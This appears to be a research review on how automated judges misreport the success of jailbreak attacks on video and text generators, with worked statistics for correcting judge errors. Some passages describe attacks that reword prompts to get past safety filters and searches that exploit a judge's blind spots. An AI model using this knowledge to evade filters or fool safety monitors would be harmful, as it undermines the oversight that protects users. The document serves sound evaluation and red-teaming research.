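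A low quality score on harmful prompts doesn't show which of these explanations is correct. The video would match a violent prompt poorly whether the generator substituted a peaceful scene for safety reasons or couldn't animate two people at once. Harmless prompts are a better test because a generator has no safety reason to deviate from them. Ma and colleagues give an example in which Gen-3 Turbo struggled to produce a coherent video of a woman dancing on a road. One example is weak evidence, but the method is sound. A study could pair each harmful prompt with a harmless one of similar difficulty, such as a fight with a dance, and report how often the generator rendered the harmless one correctly.

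A weak generator can also hide the effect of an attack. In one test of ways around text filters, Ma and colleagues altered their misinformation prompts, and CogVideoX's unsafety score fell from 30.6 to 1.3. Its quality score also fell, from 53.8 to 21.3, so the generator probably no longer followed the prompts. The altered prompts might be far more dangerous with a generator that could follow them.

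The reason for a low violation rate matters most when the generator changes. Suppose one service blocks 60% of harmful prompts and depicts half of the rest, while another blocks none but can depict only 20%. Both have a true violation rate of 20%. If an upgrade lets both generators depict 80% of the prompts they accept, the filtered service's rate rises to 32% and the unfiltered one's to 80%.

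## Does a judge stay accurate on the outputs of attacks?

A judge can agree closely with people on ordinary outputs and still do badly on the outputs of attacks. An attack study changes the material the judge grades, often the generator that made it, and usually the mix of categories. The strongest audits of this problem examine judges of text. Several of the causes of error they identify should also apply to video, although their error rates don't apply directly.

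### What changes between validation and use

Safety filters are one reason the material changes. Suppose a generator makes 50 blatant and 50 subtle violating clips, and a judge catches 95% of the blatant ones and 60% of the subtle ones, for a recall of 77.5%. If the product's filter blocks 90% of the blatant clips and 30% of the subtle ones, five blatant and 35 subtle clips reach the researcher. The judge's recall on those 40 is 64.4%. A team that validated this judge on an unfiltered open generator and then tested a filtered service would overstate its recall by 13 points. The same arithmetic applies when the mix of categories changes.

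Three tests of HarmBench classifiers on text show how much a judge's error rates can vary. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) used the validation set that HarmBench's developers built for their classifier. Liu and colleagues used text answers about videos. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used 1,040 responses that one attack drew from two language models.

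| Text outputs | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's own validation set | 97.4% | 16.0% |
| Answers about videos | 57.0% | 2.7% |
| Responses to one attack | 56.3% | 0.6% |

The classifier overstated the attack success rate on its own validation set (52.9% against a true 45.3%) and understated it on the attack outputs (3.2% against 4.6%). Some of this change may come from the reference labels, since a single annotator labeled the attack outputs. Wan and colleagues also found a more specific cause, the classifier's weakness on misinformation. It missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama-3, and 14 of those 16 were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. A validation set with little misinformation would not have revealed this. The finding probably applies to video too, where several judges have also done badly on misinformation.

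### 6,642 labels on attack outputs

The largest text audit, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026), ran five attacks on four open language models, using 100 harmful requests. The StrongREJECT judge screened the outputs, and people rated 6,642 of those it flagged on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Ratings of 3 or higher counted as harmful.

Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these outputs, half of them harmful. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a figure caption, while guessing would give 50%. Accuracy also depended on which model had produced the output. When harmful requests were sent undisguised, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of the outputs from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

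Moving the threshold wouldn't have helped much. On outputs from Llama-3.1-8B, the judge JailJudge scored a random harmful output above a random harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Accuracy also varied by category and by individual request. Keeping only the 41 requests that the judges handled best raised average accuracy to 70%. That figure is probably optimistic, because the researchers used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure accuracy. A benchmark of easily judged requests would also leave out some of the harms that are hardest to recognise.

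The title overstates the problem if readers take it to cover everything an attack produces. The set contained only outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged, so StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged every harmless output in it, including those that people labelled as clear refusals. This selection could explain most of the low accuracy. If the HarmBench classifier kept its recall of 97.4% but repeated all of StrongREJECT's false alarms, its accuracy would fall from about 90% to 48.7% on a balanced set.

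The paper also almost certainly swaps two percentages. It describes 1,437 of the outputs as harmful (78%) and 5,205 as harmless (22%), but 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total. The paper reports that the number of outputs decreases from level 1 to level 5, and if it does so at every step, levels 3 to 5 can hold at most 60% of the total, not 78%. Going by the counts, about 22% of StrongREJECT's flags in this sample were correct. That is an average over 20 combinations of attack and model, so the precision for any one of them may differ.

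The audit reveals much less about misses because nobody labelled the outputs that StrongREJECT passed. The data therefore can't show how many of those outputs were harmful, or whether the other four judges would have caught the harmful ones.

Wan and colleagues labelled attack outputs without screening them first, which helps put the near-chance accuracy in context. They applied eight automated judges to their 1,040 responses: a keyword matcher, three classifiers and four sets of instructions for GPT-4o. All eight gave the same verdict on 928 responses, or 89%. They disagreed on the other 112, which largely determine the attack success rate because they include 39 of the 48 responses that the annotator counted as successful attacks.

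Combining judges helps little if they make the same mistakes. Three of the judges that Schwinn and colleagues tested had overall accuracies between 51% and 59%. On outputs that all the other judges got wrong, these three had accuracies between 17% and 30%. For some requests, the judges were almost unanimous and still disagreed with people. This should also apply to video, since the VLMs in *Residual Guidance for Real-Time Interactive Video Generation* agreed with one another more than with a human annotator.

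The near-chance accuracy is a poor estimate of how accurate judges are on video. A language model may mention a bomb while refusing a request, and a judge may mistake the refusal for harmful content. In tests by Wan and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation classifier wrongly flagged 34 responses from Llama-3, and 32 of them appeared to be refusals. A video service usually refuses by returning no video, which removes this source of false alarms. But video judges face other difficulties, such as garbled clips from generators that couldn't render an unusual prompt. The standard of harm is also different. Schwinn and colleagues counted instructions as harmful if the model had complied, even if the instructions wouldn't work, while a video breaks a policy through what it shows.

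### Different judges on the same outputs

Gao compared the HarmBench classifier with three small general models prompted to act as judges. All four graded the same 596 responses, 45.3% of which were harmful by majority vote of three annotators. The last column follows from the others, because the reported rate equals the true rate times recall divided by precision.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Attack success rate it would report |
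|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 52.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3.0% |

A reader who saw only the precision column might choose Qwen2.5-7B, which would report less than a fifth of the true rate.

These results don't show that trained classifiers are generally better than prompted models. The classifier had the advantage of its own validation set, and Gao didn't tune the instructions for the general models or test any large commercial ones. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, GPT-4o with written criteria and a yes-or-no answer agreed most with the annotator (kappa 0.81), while OpenAI's moderation classifier agreed least (0.21). For video, the safer conclusion is that judges need testing with the exact instructions the study will use.

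Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, studied Garak, a tool that sends attack prompts to language models and scores the responses automatically. Across 25 categories of attack and three language models, they compared the verdicts of Garak's built-in judges, most of which follow fixed rules such as matching keywords, with those of Grok-4.1, a general-purpose model, on the same responses. The verdicts differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 categories, and on more than half in six of those. In one category they differed 97% of the time.

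To find out which judge was more accurate, Erez and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as a reference. In the 22 unstable categories, the built-in judges matched GPT-5.2 72% of the time and Grok-4.1 matched it 89% of the time, although the built-in judges did better in four categories. To check GPT-5.2 itself, one of the researchers labelled 200 responses and agreed with it on 93%. In ten of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.2 had counted a failed attack as a success.

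Erez and colleagues also report that attack success rates can vary by up to ±33% depending on the judge. They use the judge's error rate as the margin, so a judge that is wrong about 33% of responses gets a margin of 33 points. This margin is a worst case because it assumes that false alarms and misses don't offset each other at all.

The gap between 72% and 89% is unlikely to carry over to video, because keyword matching can't grade a clip. But the comparison is easy to repeat by running two video judges on the same clips. If the judges often disagree in a category, at least one of them is unreliable there.

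Changing the judge can also reverse a ranking. In tests by Wan and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier gave an attack success rate of 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3. OpenAI's moderation classifier gave 3.5% and 7.7%. Human labels gave 4.2% and 5.0%, too close to rank the two models. But all eight judges scored a second attack higher than the first, by 58 to 91 points. A poor judge can therefore still detect a large difference, while a difference of a few points may come entirely from the judge's errors. This should also hold for video, because it depends on the size of the errors, not the medium.

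### How repeated attempts accumulate false positives

Many studies give an attack several tries at each request and count a success if the judge flags any of the outputs. If none of the outputs is a violation and the judge's errors are independent, false alarms add up over attempts as they do over frames. At a false-positive rate of *f*, the chance of at least one false success in *k* attempts is:

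1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

With a false-positive rate of 5%, ten harmless attempts produce at least one "success" 40% of the time.

| False-positive rate per video | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 99.4% |

This makes comparisons unfair when attacks get different numbers of tries. If neither of two attacks ever produced a violation, their measured success rates would still be 5% for the one with a single try and 40% for the one with ten.

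For video, the effect compounds with the any-frame rule. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of frames and sees ten frames per video has ten chances to err on each video. With ten videos per request, it has 100 chances, and the false success rate reaches 63.4% if the errors are independent.

As with frames, correlated errors reduce the effect. In the extreme case, the judge would always wrongly flag the outputs for 5% of the requests and never flag the others, so the false success rate would stay at 5% after ten tries. The true rate for a judge with a 5% false-positive rate should usually lie between 5% and 40%, and researchers can measure it by running the full procedure on harmless requests.

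One of the attacks that Schwinn and colleagues audited makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. To keep the chance of a false success below 5% across that many independent attempts, the judge could wrongly flag only about one in 195,000 harmless outputs. In one of the paper's comparisons, this attack had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after the researchers adjusted for the share of flags that were correct.

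Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged outputs per request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flags are correct and the errors are independent, a set of five flagged outputs has a 71% chance of containing at least one real success, compared with 22% for a single output. This helps only when the model sometimes complies. If it never does, all the flags for that request are wrong, and collecting more makes a false success look better supported. A person who checks the flagged outputs can tell which is the case.

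### When the judge's score guides the search

Some attacks use a judge's score to decide which attempts to keep or develop. A high score may mean that an output violates the policy, or that the judge has overrated a harmless one. The score does not distinguish these cases, so the attack keeps both. If the same judge then counts the successes, the overrated outputs are included in the attack success rate. This can raise the rate faster than repeated attempts alone, because the attack favours outputs that the judge tends to overrate.

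*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) illustrates the problem with five attacks on a language model. Three general-purpose models took turns as the judge, both guiding the attack and scoring the result. For one attack, the success rate was 6% with Qwen as the judge and 88% with Gemma. For every attack, the highest and lowest rates differed by at least 60 percentage points. These gaps reflect both how each judge influenced the attack's outputs and how it scored them. Scoring all the final outputs with one independent judge would separate the two effects.

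The closest visual evidence is in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026). It concerns whether still images match harmless prompts, such as one object to the left of another, not whether they violate a policy. For each of 398 prompts, a VLM chose the best of 16 images from one generator. A VLM from a different family then judged the chosen image and one unselected image from a version of the generator that had been trained further. People judged the same images.

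| | Chosen from 16 | Single image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct according to people | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| Correct according to the VLM judge | 77.1% | 76.6% |
| Correct images that the VLM judge passed | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Wrong images that the VLM judge passed | 34.7% | 18.8% |

The VLM judge recognised correct images from both sources equally well, but it accepted nearly twice the share of wrong images when another VLM had chosen them, so it missed the 5.5-point advantage that people saw for the single images. Bhatnagar attributes this to the selection, which favours mistakes that VLMs tend to overlook. The two sets came from different versions of the generator, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of selection. But two other VLM judges, one from another family and one four times as large, accepted the wrong choices in the same way.

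A second VLM may therefore not be enough for the final count in a video attack study. A different kind of judge could share fewer errors with the one that guided the search, but it can introduce its own bias. Bhatnagar's other judge, an object detector with a colour classifier, resembled the system that had guided the generator's further training. It passed 89.7% of the correct images from the further-trained generator but only 78.9% of the correct images that the VLM had chosen, so the advantage it measured for the further-trained generator was about twice as large as the one people saw. Human labels on the selected outputs avoid both problems, which labels on a random sample of the generator's outputs would not reveal.

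A search can also make a judge miss violations. If an attack keeps the outputs that a product's safety filter accepts, and the judge uses similar technology, the judge may overlook the surviving violations too. In Gao's tests of text judges, adding harmless material around a harmful response, without altering the response itself, reversed 57% to 100% of the correct detections by prompted models and 3.4% of those by the HarmBench classifier. These percentages apply only to text, because a clip has no direct equivalent of an added sentence.

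### When the judge reads the prompt

A VLM judge may rely more on the text it receives than on the picture. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) showed VLMs an image, a question about it and two written answers, asked which answer was better, and then repeated the test without the image. GPT-4o's agreement with human choices fell only from 66.5% to 65.5% on one benchmark and from 61.1% to 57.9% on another. None of the six models in this comparison lost much more than four points, and two did slightly better without the image on one benchmark.

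Zou and colleagues found that the models favoured the more informative answer, meaning the one with more explanation or detail. On the first benchmark, GPT-4o chose correctly 85.3% of the time when people preferred the more informative answer, but only 26.3% when they preferred the other. The models could often answer the question correctly when asked directly, so they could read the image but didn't use that ability when judging.

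A judge of generated video answers a question about the picture itself rather than choosing between two answers, so the 2026 results don't show that video judges ignore their frames. But the prompt in an attack study often describes a violation that the clip doesn't show, and a judge could similarly rely on the text over the frames.

Even occasional reliance on the prompt could greatly inflate the reported attack success rate. Suppose a judge with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate instead ignores the frames for a random 20% of clips and flags any clip whose prompt requests a violation. Its recall rises to 92%, but its false-positive rate rises to 24%. If 10% of the clips are violations, the reported attack success rate rises from 13.5% to 30.8%.

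The effect can reverse when an attack rewords a forbidden request to look harmless. A judge that reads the reworded prompt may interpret an ambiguous clip as harmless, while one that reads the original request may interpret the same clip as a violation. A study that gives its judge the reworded prompt for one attack and the original request for another could therefore produce a difference between the attacks even if their videos were identical. In the text audit by Schwinn and colleagues, the human labellers always saw the original request. Always giving a video judge the original request would at least keep the wording constant.

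Telling the judge to ignore the prompt may not be enough. Potter and colleagues and Miao and colleagues both told their judges to base the verdict on the frames, but neither group measured how well the judge complied. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) has a design that would suit such a test, although its 13 VLM judges had the reverse task of labelling text while ignoring an irrelevant or misleading image. It compares each judge's labels with and without the image, and separately removes only the instruction to ignore the image.

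For video, researchers could have the judge score the same clips with the original request, with an unrelated harmless prompt and with no prompt, and compare the verdicts with human labels. If the judge flags more clips when it sees the original request, and most of the extra clips don't show what was requested, the request is causing false alarms. If the request helps the judge correctly flag clips of a real person it doesn't otherwise recognise, removing the request would make the judge miss violations.

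## How can a study correct for its judge's errors?

Every correction starts with clips that both people and the judge have labelled. Researchers measure how often the judge errs on these clips and use that to adjust the rate it reported for the full set. Most of the research concerns judges of text, but the same arithmetic works for video because it needs only yes-or-no verdicts.

### Working back from the error rates

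If researchers know a judge's recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, they can take the formula for the reported rate *q* and solve it for the true violation rate *p*:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for screening tests, which also produce false positives and false negatives. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model judges. In the running example, the judge has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, and its uncorrected rate is 13.5%. The corrected rate is (0.135 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or 10%, which is the true rate.

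The example works out exactly because it treats both error rates as known, but in practice they are estimates. If the 5% came from 5 errors on 100 acceptable videos, the 95% interval for the false-positive rate would run from 1.6% to 11.3%, and the corrected rate could be anywhere from about 13% down to 3%.

| Acceptable videos labelled | Judge's errors | 95% interval for the false-positive rate | Corrected rate |
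|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1.6% to 11.3% | 13% to 3% |
| 400 | 20 | 3.1% to 7.6% | 12% to 7% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.7% to 6.5% | 11% to 8% |

Uncertainty about recall affects the corrected rate much less here because violations are rare. If the 90% recall was measured on 100 violating videos, its confidence interval is 82.4% to 95.1%, and the corrected rate falls only from 11.0% to 9.4% across that range.

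The formula can also give impossible answers. If a strong defence brings the reported rate down to 4% and the estimated false-positive rate is 5%, the corrected rate is −1.2%. Lee and colleagues replace negative values with zero. When recall is close to the false-positive rate, dividing by the small difference between them magnifies every error. With Gemini's error rates on TikTok videos, a one-point error in the reported rate becomes a 2.5-point error in the corrected one.

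An honest interval has to include the uncertainty in all three inputs. The formula that Lee and colleagues use is approximately:

(standard error)² = [*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)²·*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *p*²·*r*(1 − *r*)/*m*₁] ÷ (*r* − *f*)²

Here *n* is the number of videos with only a judge's verdict, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of acceptable and violating videos that people labelled. With 1,000 judged videos and 100 labelled videos of each kind, the result is 10% plus or minus 5.2 percentage points. About three-quarters of the squared error comes from the false-positive rate and about 2% from recall.

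Labelling more acceptable videos and fewer violating ones would therefore help. By the rule Lee and colleagues derive, the best split of 200 labels is about 164 acceptable and 36 violating, which narrows the margin to 4.5 points. Researchers can't tell which videos are violating before labelling them, but a random sample of 200, with about 180 acceptable and 20 violating videos, would give an equally narrow margin.

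Lee and colleagues tested their full interval, which includes an adjustment for small samples, on a simulated judge with 90% recall and a 30% false-positive rate. They ran 10,000 simulations per setting, each with 1,000 judged items and 200 labelled ones. The corrected interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. The ordinary interval around the judge's raw rate almost never contained it, except at a few true rates where the judge's errors cancelled out.

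### When people alone do better

A study in which people label 200 randomly chosen clips can estimate the rate from those labels alone, without the judge. If the true rate is 10%, this estimate has a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points, slightly smaller than the 4.5 points from the Rogan–Gladen estimator with the same labels and 1,000 judged videos.

Lee and colleagues calculated when using a judge improves on human labels alone, assuming many labels and unlimited judge verdicts. A judge that is right about 90% of violating items and 90% of acceptable ones helps only if the true violation rate is between about 17% and 83%. A judge with less than about 85% accuracy on both never helps. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of people's preferences between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough to help. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

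This result is awkward for studies of strong defences, where true rates are low. They may get a better estimate of the overall rate from the human-labelled sample alone. The judge would still help them find examples and see which categories need more labels.

### Labelling some of each verdict

Another approach is to sample responses separately for each of the judge's verdicts. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) did this in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* for a GPT-4o-mini judge of text. Without seeing the verdicts, two of the researchers labelled 100 responses that the judge had classified as unsafe and 100 that it had classified as safe. They found 1 error among the "unsafe" verdicts and 13 among the "safe" ones.

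The true rate is then the correct flags plus the violations hidden among the unflagged outputs. If the judge flags 20% of all outputs, the estimate is:

0.20 × 0.99 + 0.80 × 0.13 = 30.2%

The judge missed a third of the violations, even though it agreed with people 93% of the time in the sample. The 13% applies to four-fifths of the outputs, so it also accounts for most of the uncertainty. Its 95% interval is 7% to 21%, which puts the true violation rate between about 25% and 37%.

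Estimating recall from this kind of sample requires weighting, because the sample contains as many flagged responses as unflagged ones, while the full set has four times as many unflagged ones. The judge had flagged 99 of the 112 responses that people called unsafe, so unweighted recall is 88%. Weighted recall is 0.198 ÷ 0.302, or 66%. Using the unweighted error rates in the Rogan–Gladen formula would give a corrected rate of 21.6% instead of 30.2%.

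Multiplying the reported rate by precision is simpler but leaves out the misses. It gives 19.8% in this example. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects its attack success rates this way because people labelled only flagged outputs. The paper's reason for this is that most attempts fail, so labelling unflagged outputs would mostly confirm that they are harmless. But multiplying by precision can only lower a rate, and a judge that misses many violations needs a correction upwards. The result is best read as the share of all outputs that the judge flagged correctly.

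Checking a small sample of unflagged videos by hand would at least limit how many violations the judge could have missed. If people check 100 of these videos and find no violations, the true share of unflagged videos with violations could still be as high as 3.6%. If the judge leaves 80% of all videos unflagged, the missed violations would add at most about 2.9 percentage points to the overall violation rate.

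### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the judge's verdicts on every video and corrects them with the average difference between people and the judge on a random sample:

corrected rate = judge's rate on the unlabelled videos + (people's rate − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

Suppose the judge flags 13.5% of 1,000 videos. In another 200 from the same source, people find violations in 21 (10.5%) and the judge flags 28 (14.0%). The judge's rate is 3.5 points too high on this sample, so the corrected rate for the 1,000 videos is 13.5% − 3.5%, or 10.0%. This method doesn't require separate estimates of recall or the false-positive rate.

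A refinement called PPI++ starts from the people's rate and lets the judge adjust it:

corrected rate = people's rate + λ × (judge's rate on the unlabelled videos − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

The weight λ depends on how informative the judge is. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives the best value as approximately *p*(1 − *p*)(*r* − *f*) ÷ [*q*(1 − *q*)], which is 0.66 for this judge. The labelled sample happened to contain slightly more flagged videos than the rest (14.0% against 13.5%), so the estimate falls from 10.5% to 10.2%. If the judge were useless, λ would be close to zero and the estimate would be the rate from the human labels.

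PPI++ makes better use of the same labels than the methods above. Its margin in this example is about 3.1 points, compared with 4.2 for human labels alone. People working without the judge would have to label about 360 videos to get the same margin.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates. It is unclear how that condition applies to video, where the judge and the generator do different jobs.

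### What each correction assumes

If researchers label a random sample of the study's own outputs, any of these methods except multiplying by precision can work. The methods give different results when the labels come from other outputs. Suppose researchers label outputs from an undefended generator, where the true rate is 60%, and use those labels to correct the rate for a defended one, where the true rate is 10%. The judge has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate in both conditions, and the sample is large enough to ignore chance.

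| Correction | What must be the same in both conditions | Corrected rate (true rate 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | Recall and false-positive rate | 10.0% |
| Multiplying by precision | Precision, with no missed violations | 13.0% |
| PPI | Average difference between people and judge | 17.5% |
| Sample of both verdicts | Share of each verdict that is wrong | 24.8% |
| PPI++ | Share of each verdict that is wrong | 24.8% |

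The last two fail badly because a verdict's reliability depends on how common violations are. Violations make up 13.6% of the videos that the judge passes in the undefended condition, but only 1.2% in the defended one. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation that varied the share of positive labels in the labelled sample. Rogan–Gladen estimates stayed close to the true value, while those from the alternatives they tested did not.

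The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. If the defence also makes the remaining violations fainter, so that recall falls to 70%, the judge reports a rate of 11.5% and the correction lowers it to 7.6%, which makes the defence look better than it is. A change of generator or category can have the same effect, and detecting it requires labels from the new condition.

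Kumar and colleagues conclude from their own sample that the judge's misses make their method's advantage look smaller than it is. Averaged over three benchmarks, their method reduced the reported rate of harmful responses from 23.5% to 9.9%, a gap of 13.6 points. If the judge's recall and false-positive rate are the same for both training methods, the true gap is larger. But if 13% of "safe" verdicts are wrong for both methods, the rates become 33.2% and 21.5%, and the gap shrinks to 11.7 points.

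Neither assumption is safe. Kumar and colleagues pooled their 200 labels over three models, three benchmarks and three training conditions, or about seven labels per combination. One of the conditions had no safety training. Models in that condition produced far more harmful responses, so more of their "safe" verdicts were probably wrong than those of the trained models. The gap may well be conservative, as they say, but establishing that would take labels from each training condition.

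### Comparing two attacks

Using one pair of error rates for two attacks halves the labelling, but the resulting Rogan–Gladen correction cannot change the order of the two reported rates, because it subtracts the same number from both and divides both by the same number. In the earlier example, the judge caught 70% of attack A's violations and 95% of attack B's. If that difference put the attacks in the wrong order, a shared correction would leave them in that order.

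| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| True violation rate | 30.0% | 24.0% |
| Reported rate | 24.5% | 26.6% |
| Corrected with pooled recall (81%) | 25.6% | 28.4% |
| Corrected with each attack's own recall | 30.0% | 24.0% |

The pooled correction leaves the wrong attack ahead and widens its lead from 2.1 points to 2.8.

Fiedler found a much larger reversal in real data. A language model, Mistral Large, judged whether two other models had answered biology questions correctly. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3). Because the interval excludes zero, a reader would have had good reason to believe, wrongly, that Gemma 3 was less accurate.

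Using separate error rates for each model removed the bias towards the wrong answer but gave an interval too wide to be useful, from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 ahead. Recall minus the false-positive rate was only 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 for Qwen, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, by 14.9 points, but its interval (5.9 to 23.7) still missed the true difference.

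Fiedler recommends reporting recall minus the false-positive rate for each model, and the difference between the models, as warning signs. But a shared correction can mislead even when this check finds no problem. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the data showed no clear difference in how well Mistral Large judged them, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

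For video, this means having people label a sample from each attack or defence that the main claims compare. A study of five attacks on four generators has 20 combinations, so having three people label 200 videos for each would take 12,000 viewings. Few teams can do that much labelling, but they could label samples for only the two or three comparisons in the abstract and present the rest as uncorrected.

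Confidence intervals for a comparison also need to account for the study's design. Fiedler uses the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the data at random and measures how much the result changes. When two attacks use the same prompts, each redraw should keep a prompt's results together. The same applies when a generator returns several videos per prompt, because four versions of one scene provide less information than four unrelated scenes.

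### Uncertain reference labels

All these corrections estimate the violation rate according to the human labels, so any errors in those labels remain. Lee and colleagues assume that human disagreement is absent or already resolved, which is a strong assumption for borderline material. In the running example, if annotators wrongly label 2% of acceptable videos as violations, a perfect correction gives 11.8% instead of the true 10%.

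Researchers can show how much this matters by repeating the correction with close votes counted each way. Suppose the people in the PPI example voted three to two on 6 of the 21 violations and on 8 of the acceptable videos. The violation rate from their votes would be 7.5% if all the close votes counted as acceptable and 14.5% if they counted as violations. That range is wider than the statistical margin, so reporting only the margin would hide how uncertain the annotators were.

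### Do several judges help?

A panel of judges can be treated as a single judge with its own recall and false-positive rate, and its voting rule determines the tradeoff between them. If two judges each have 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, and their errors are independent, flagging a video when either judge flags it gives 99% recall and a 9.75% false-positive rate. Requiring both to flag it gives 81% and 0.25%. If 10% of the videos are defective, the first rule flags 18.7% of all videos and the second flags 8.3%.

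Majority voting promises to reduce both kinds of error, but it relies on judges making different mistakes. Kohli tested this with nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, a text task in which 100 people had labelled every item. The effective number of independent votes is:

*k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation between the judges' errors]

On the main dataset, the correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. The nine-judge panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On the other two datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors.

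Results from safety evaluations are similar. Erez and colleagues took the majority vote of GPT-4o, Phi-4 and Grok-4.1 on attacks against language models. The vote matched their reference model 88.1% of the time, while Grok-4.1 alone matched it 89.3% of the time. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the average of several judges' scores had no clear relationship with human ratings.

None of these studies used video, but video judges disagree with each other and share errors, as described earlier, so there is little reason to expect better results from them. A team with money for either eight more judges or a few hundred human labels should buy the labels.

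### Sending uncertain cases to people

Disagreement between judges is more useful for deciding what people should review. Comparing two judges category by category, as Erez and colleagues did, could show a video study which categories most need human labels. Sending people every clip on which the judges disagree takes more human work. The three judges that Jiang and colleagues tested split on 37.71% of outputs, so people would have had to review about 12,300 clips.

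Unanimous verdicts also need checking. In Kohli's main dataset, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of them. A study that had people check only the 681 split votes would miss those 29 errors.

A study can also use a single judge's confidence to choose cases for manual review. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses conformal prediction to put an interval around a judge's rating, aiming for the interval to contain the human rating 90% of the time. A narrow interval suggests less need for manual review. The paper tested ratings of summaries and reasoning, so a video study would need its own labelled clips to set the intervals.

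Whichever signal a study uses, it should also check a random sample of the confident verdicts. Suppose a judge is uncertain about 200 of 1,000 clips, and people find 70 violations among them. Of the remaining 800, the judge confidently flags 60 and passes 740. People check all 60 flagged clips and confirm 57 violations. They then check a random fifth of the passed clips (148) and find 2 violations, which implies about 10 among the 740.

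| Group | Clips | Checked by people | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 200 | 200 | 70 |
| Confidently flagged | 60 | 60 | 57 |
| Confidently passed | 740 | 148 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 408 | 137 |

The estimate is 13.7%, but the small sample of passed clips leaves a range of about 13% to 16%. The estimate doesn't depend on the judge's error rates staying constant, because people checked part of every group. Without the random check of passed clips, the estimate would have been 12.7%, with no way to tell how many violations the judge had confidently passed.

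### Choosing a threshold on held-out labels

A better threshold can reduce errors before any correction. But if a study chooses the threshold on the same labels it uses to measure the judge's accuracy, the threshold will fit chance features of that sample. Liu and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation to avoid this with their judge of text answers. They divided 1,132 labelled answers into five parts, chose the threshold on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set.

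The judge's false-positive rate fell from 18.4% to 12.3%, while its false-negative rate rose from 4.7% to 5.8%. Some of the improvement may come from how the score is calculated. It is an average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, rather than just the model's final answer.

The judge's remaining errors still bias the reported violation rate. At a true rate of 10%, the judge would have reported 26.1% before the change and 20.5% after it. Liu and colleagues chose the threshold at which the judge agreed best with people, which doesn't guarantee an accurate rate. A threshold at which false alarms and misses cancel would give an accurate rate only while the true share of violations stayed the same.

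Splitting the clips at random also makes the test too easy for an attack study, because clips from the same attack end up in both parts. Holding out a whole attack or generator would be a harder and more relevant test. If the threshold works well on the other attacks but not on the one held out, researchers know not to rely on it for new attacks.

### What a paper should report

Fiedler ends with a checklist for studies that use model judges of text. Adapted to generated video, a useful report would include:

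- The judge's exact version and the date of the run, since a commercial model can change under the same name.
- The full instructions, including the policy text and whether the judge received the original request, a reworded prompt or neither.
- The number and timing of the frames, whether the judge had sound, and the rule for combining frame verdicts.
- The threshold, how the researchers chose it, and which labels they used to choose it.
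- The human sample: how many clips from each condition, how the researchers selected them, how many people labelled each one, and how often the vote was close. Annotators should not see the judge's verdict or know which attack or defence produced the clip. Kumar and colleagues hid the equivalent information from theirs.
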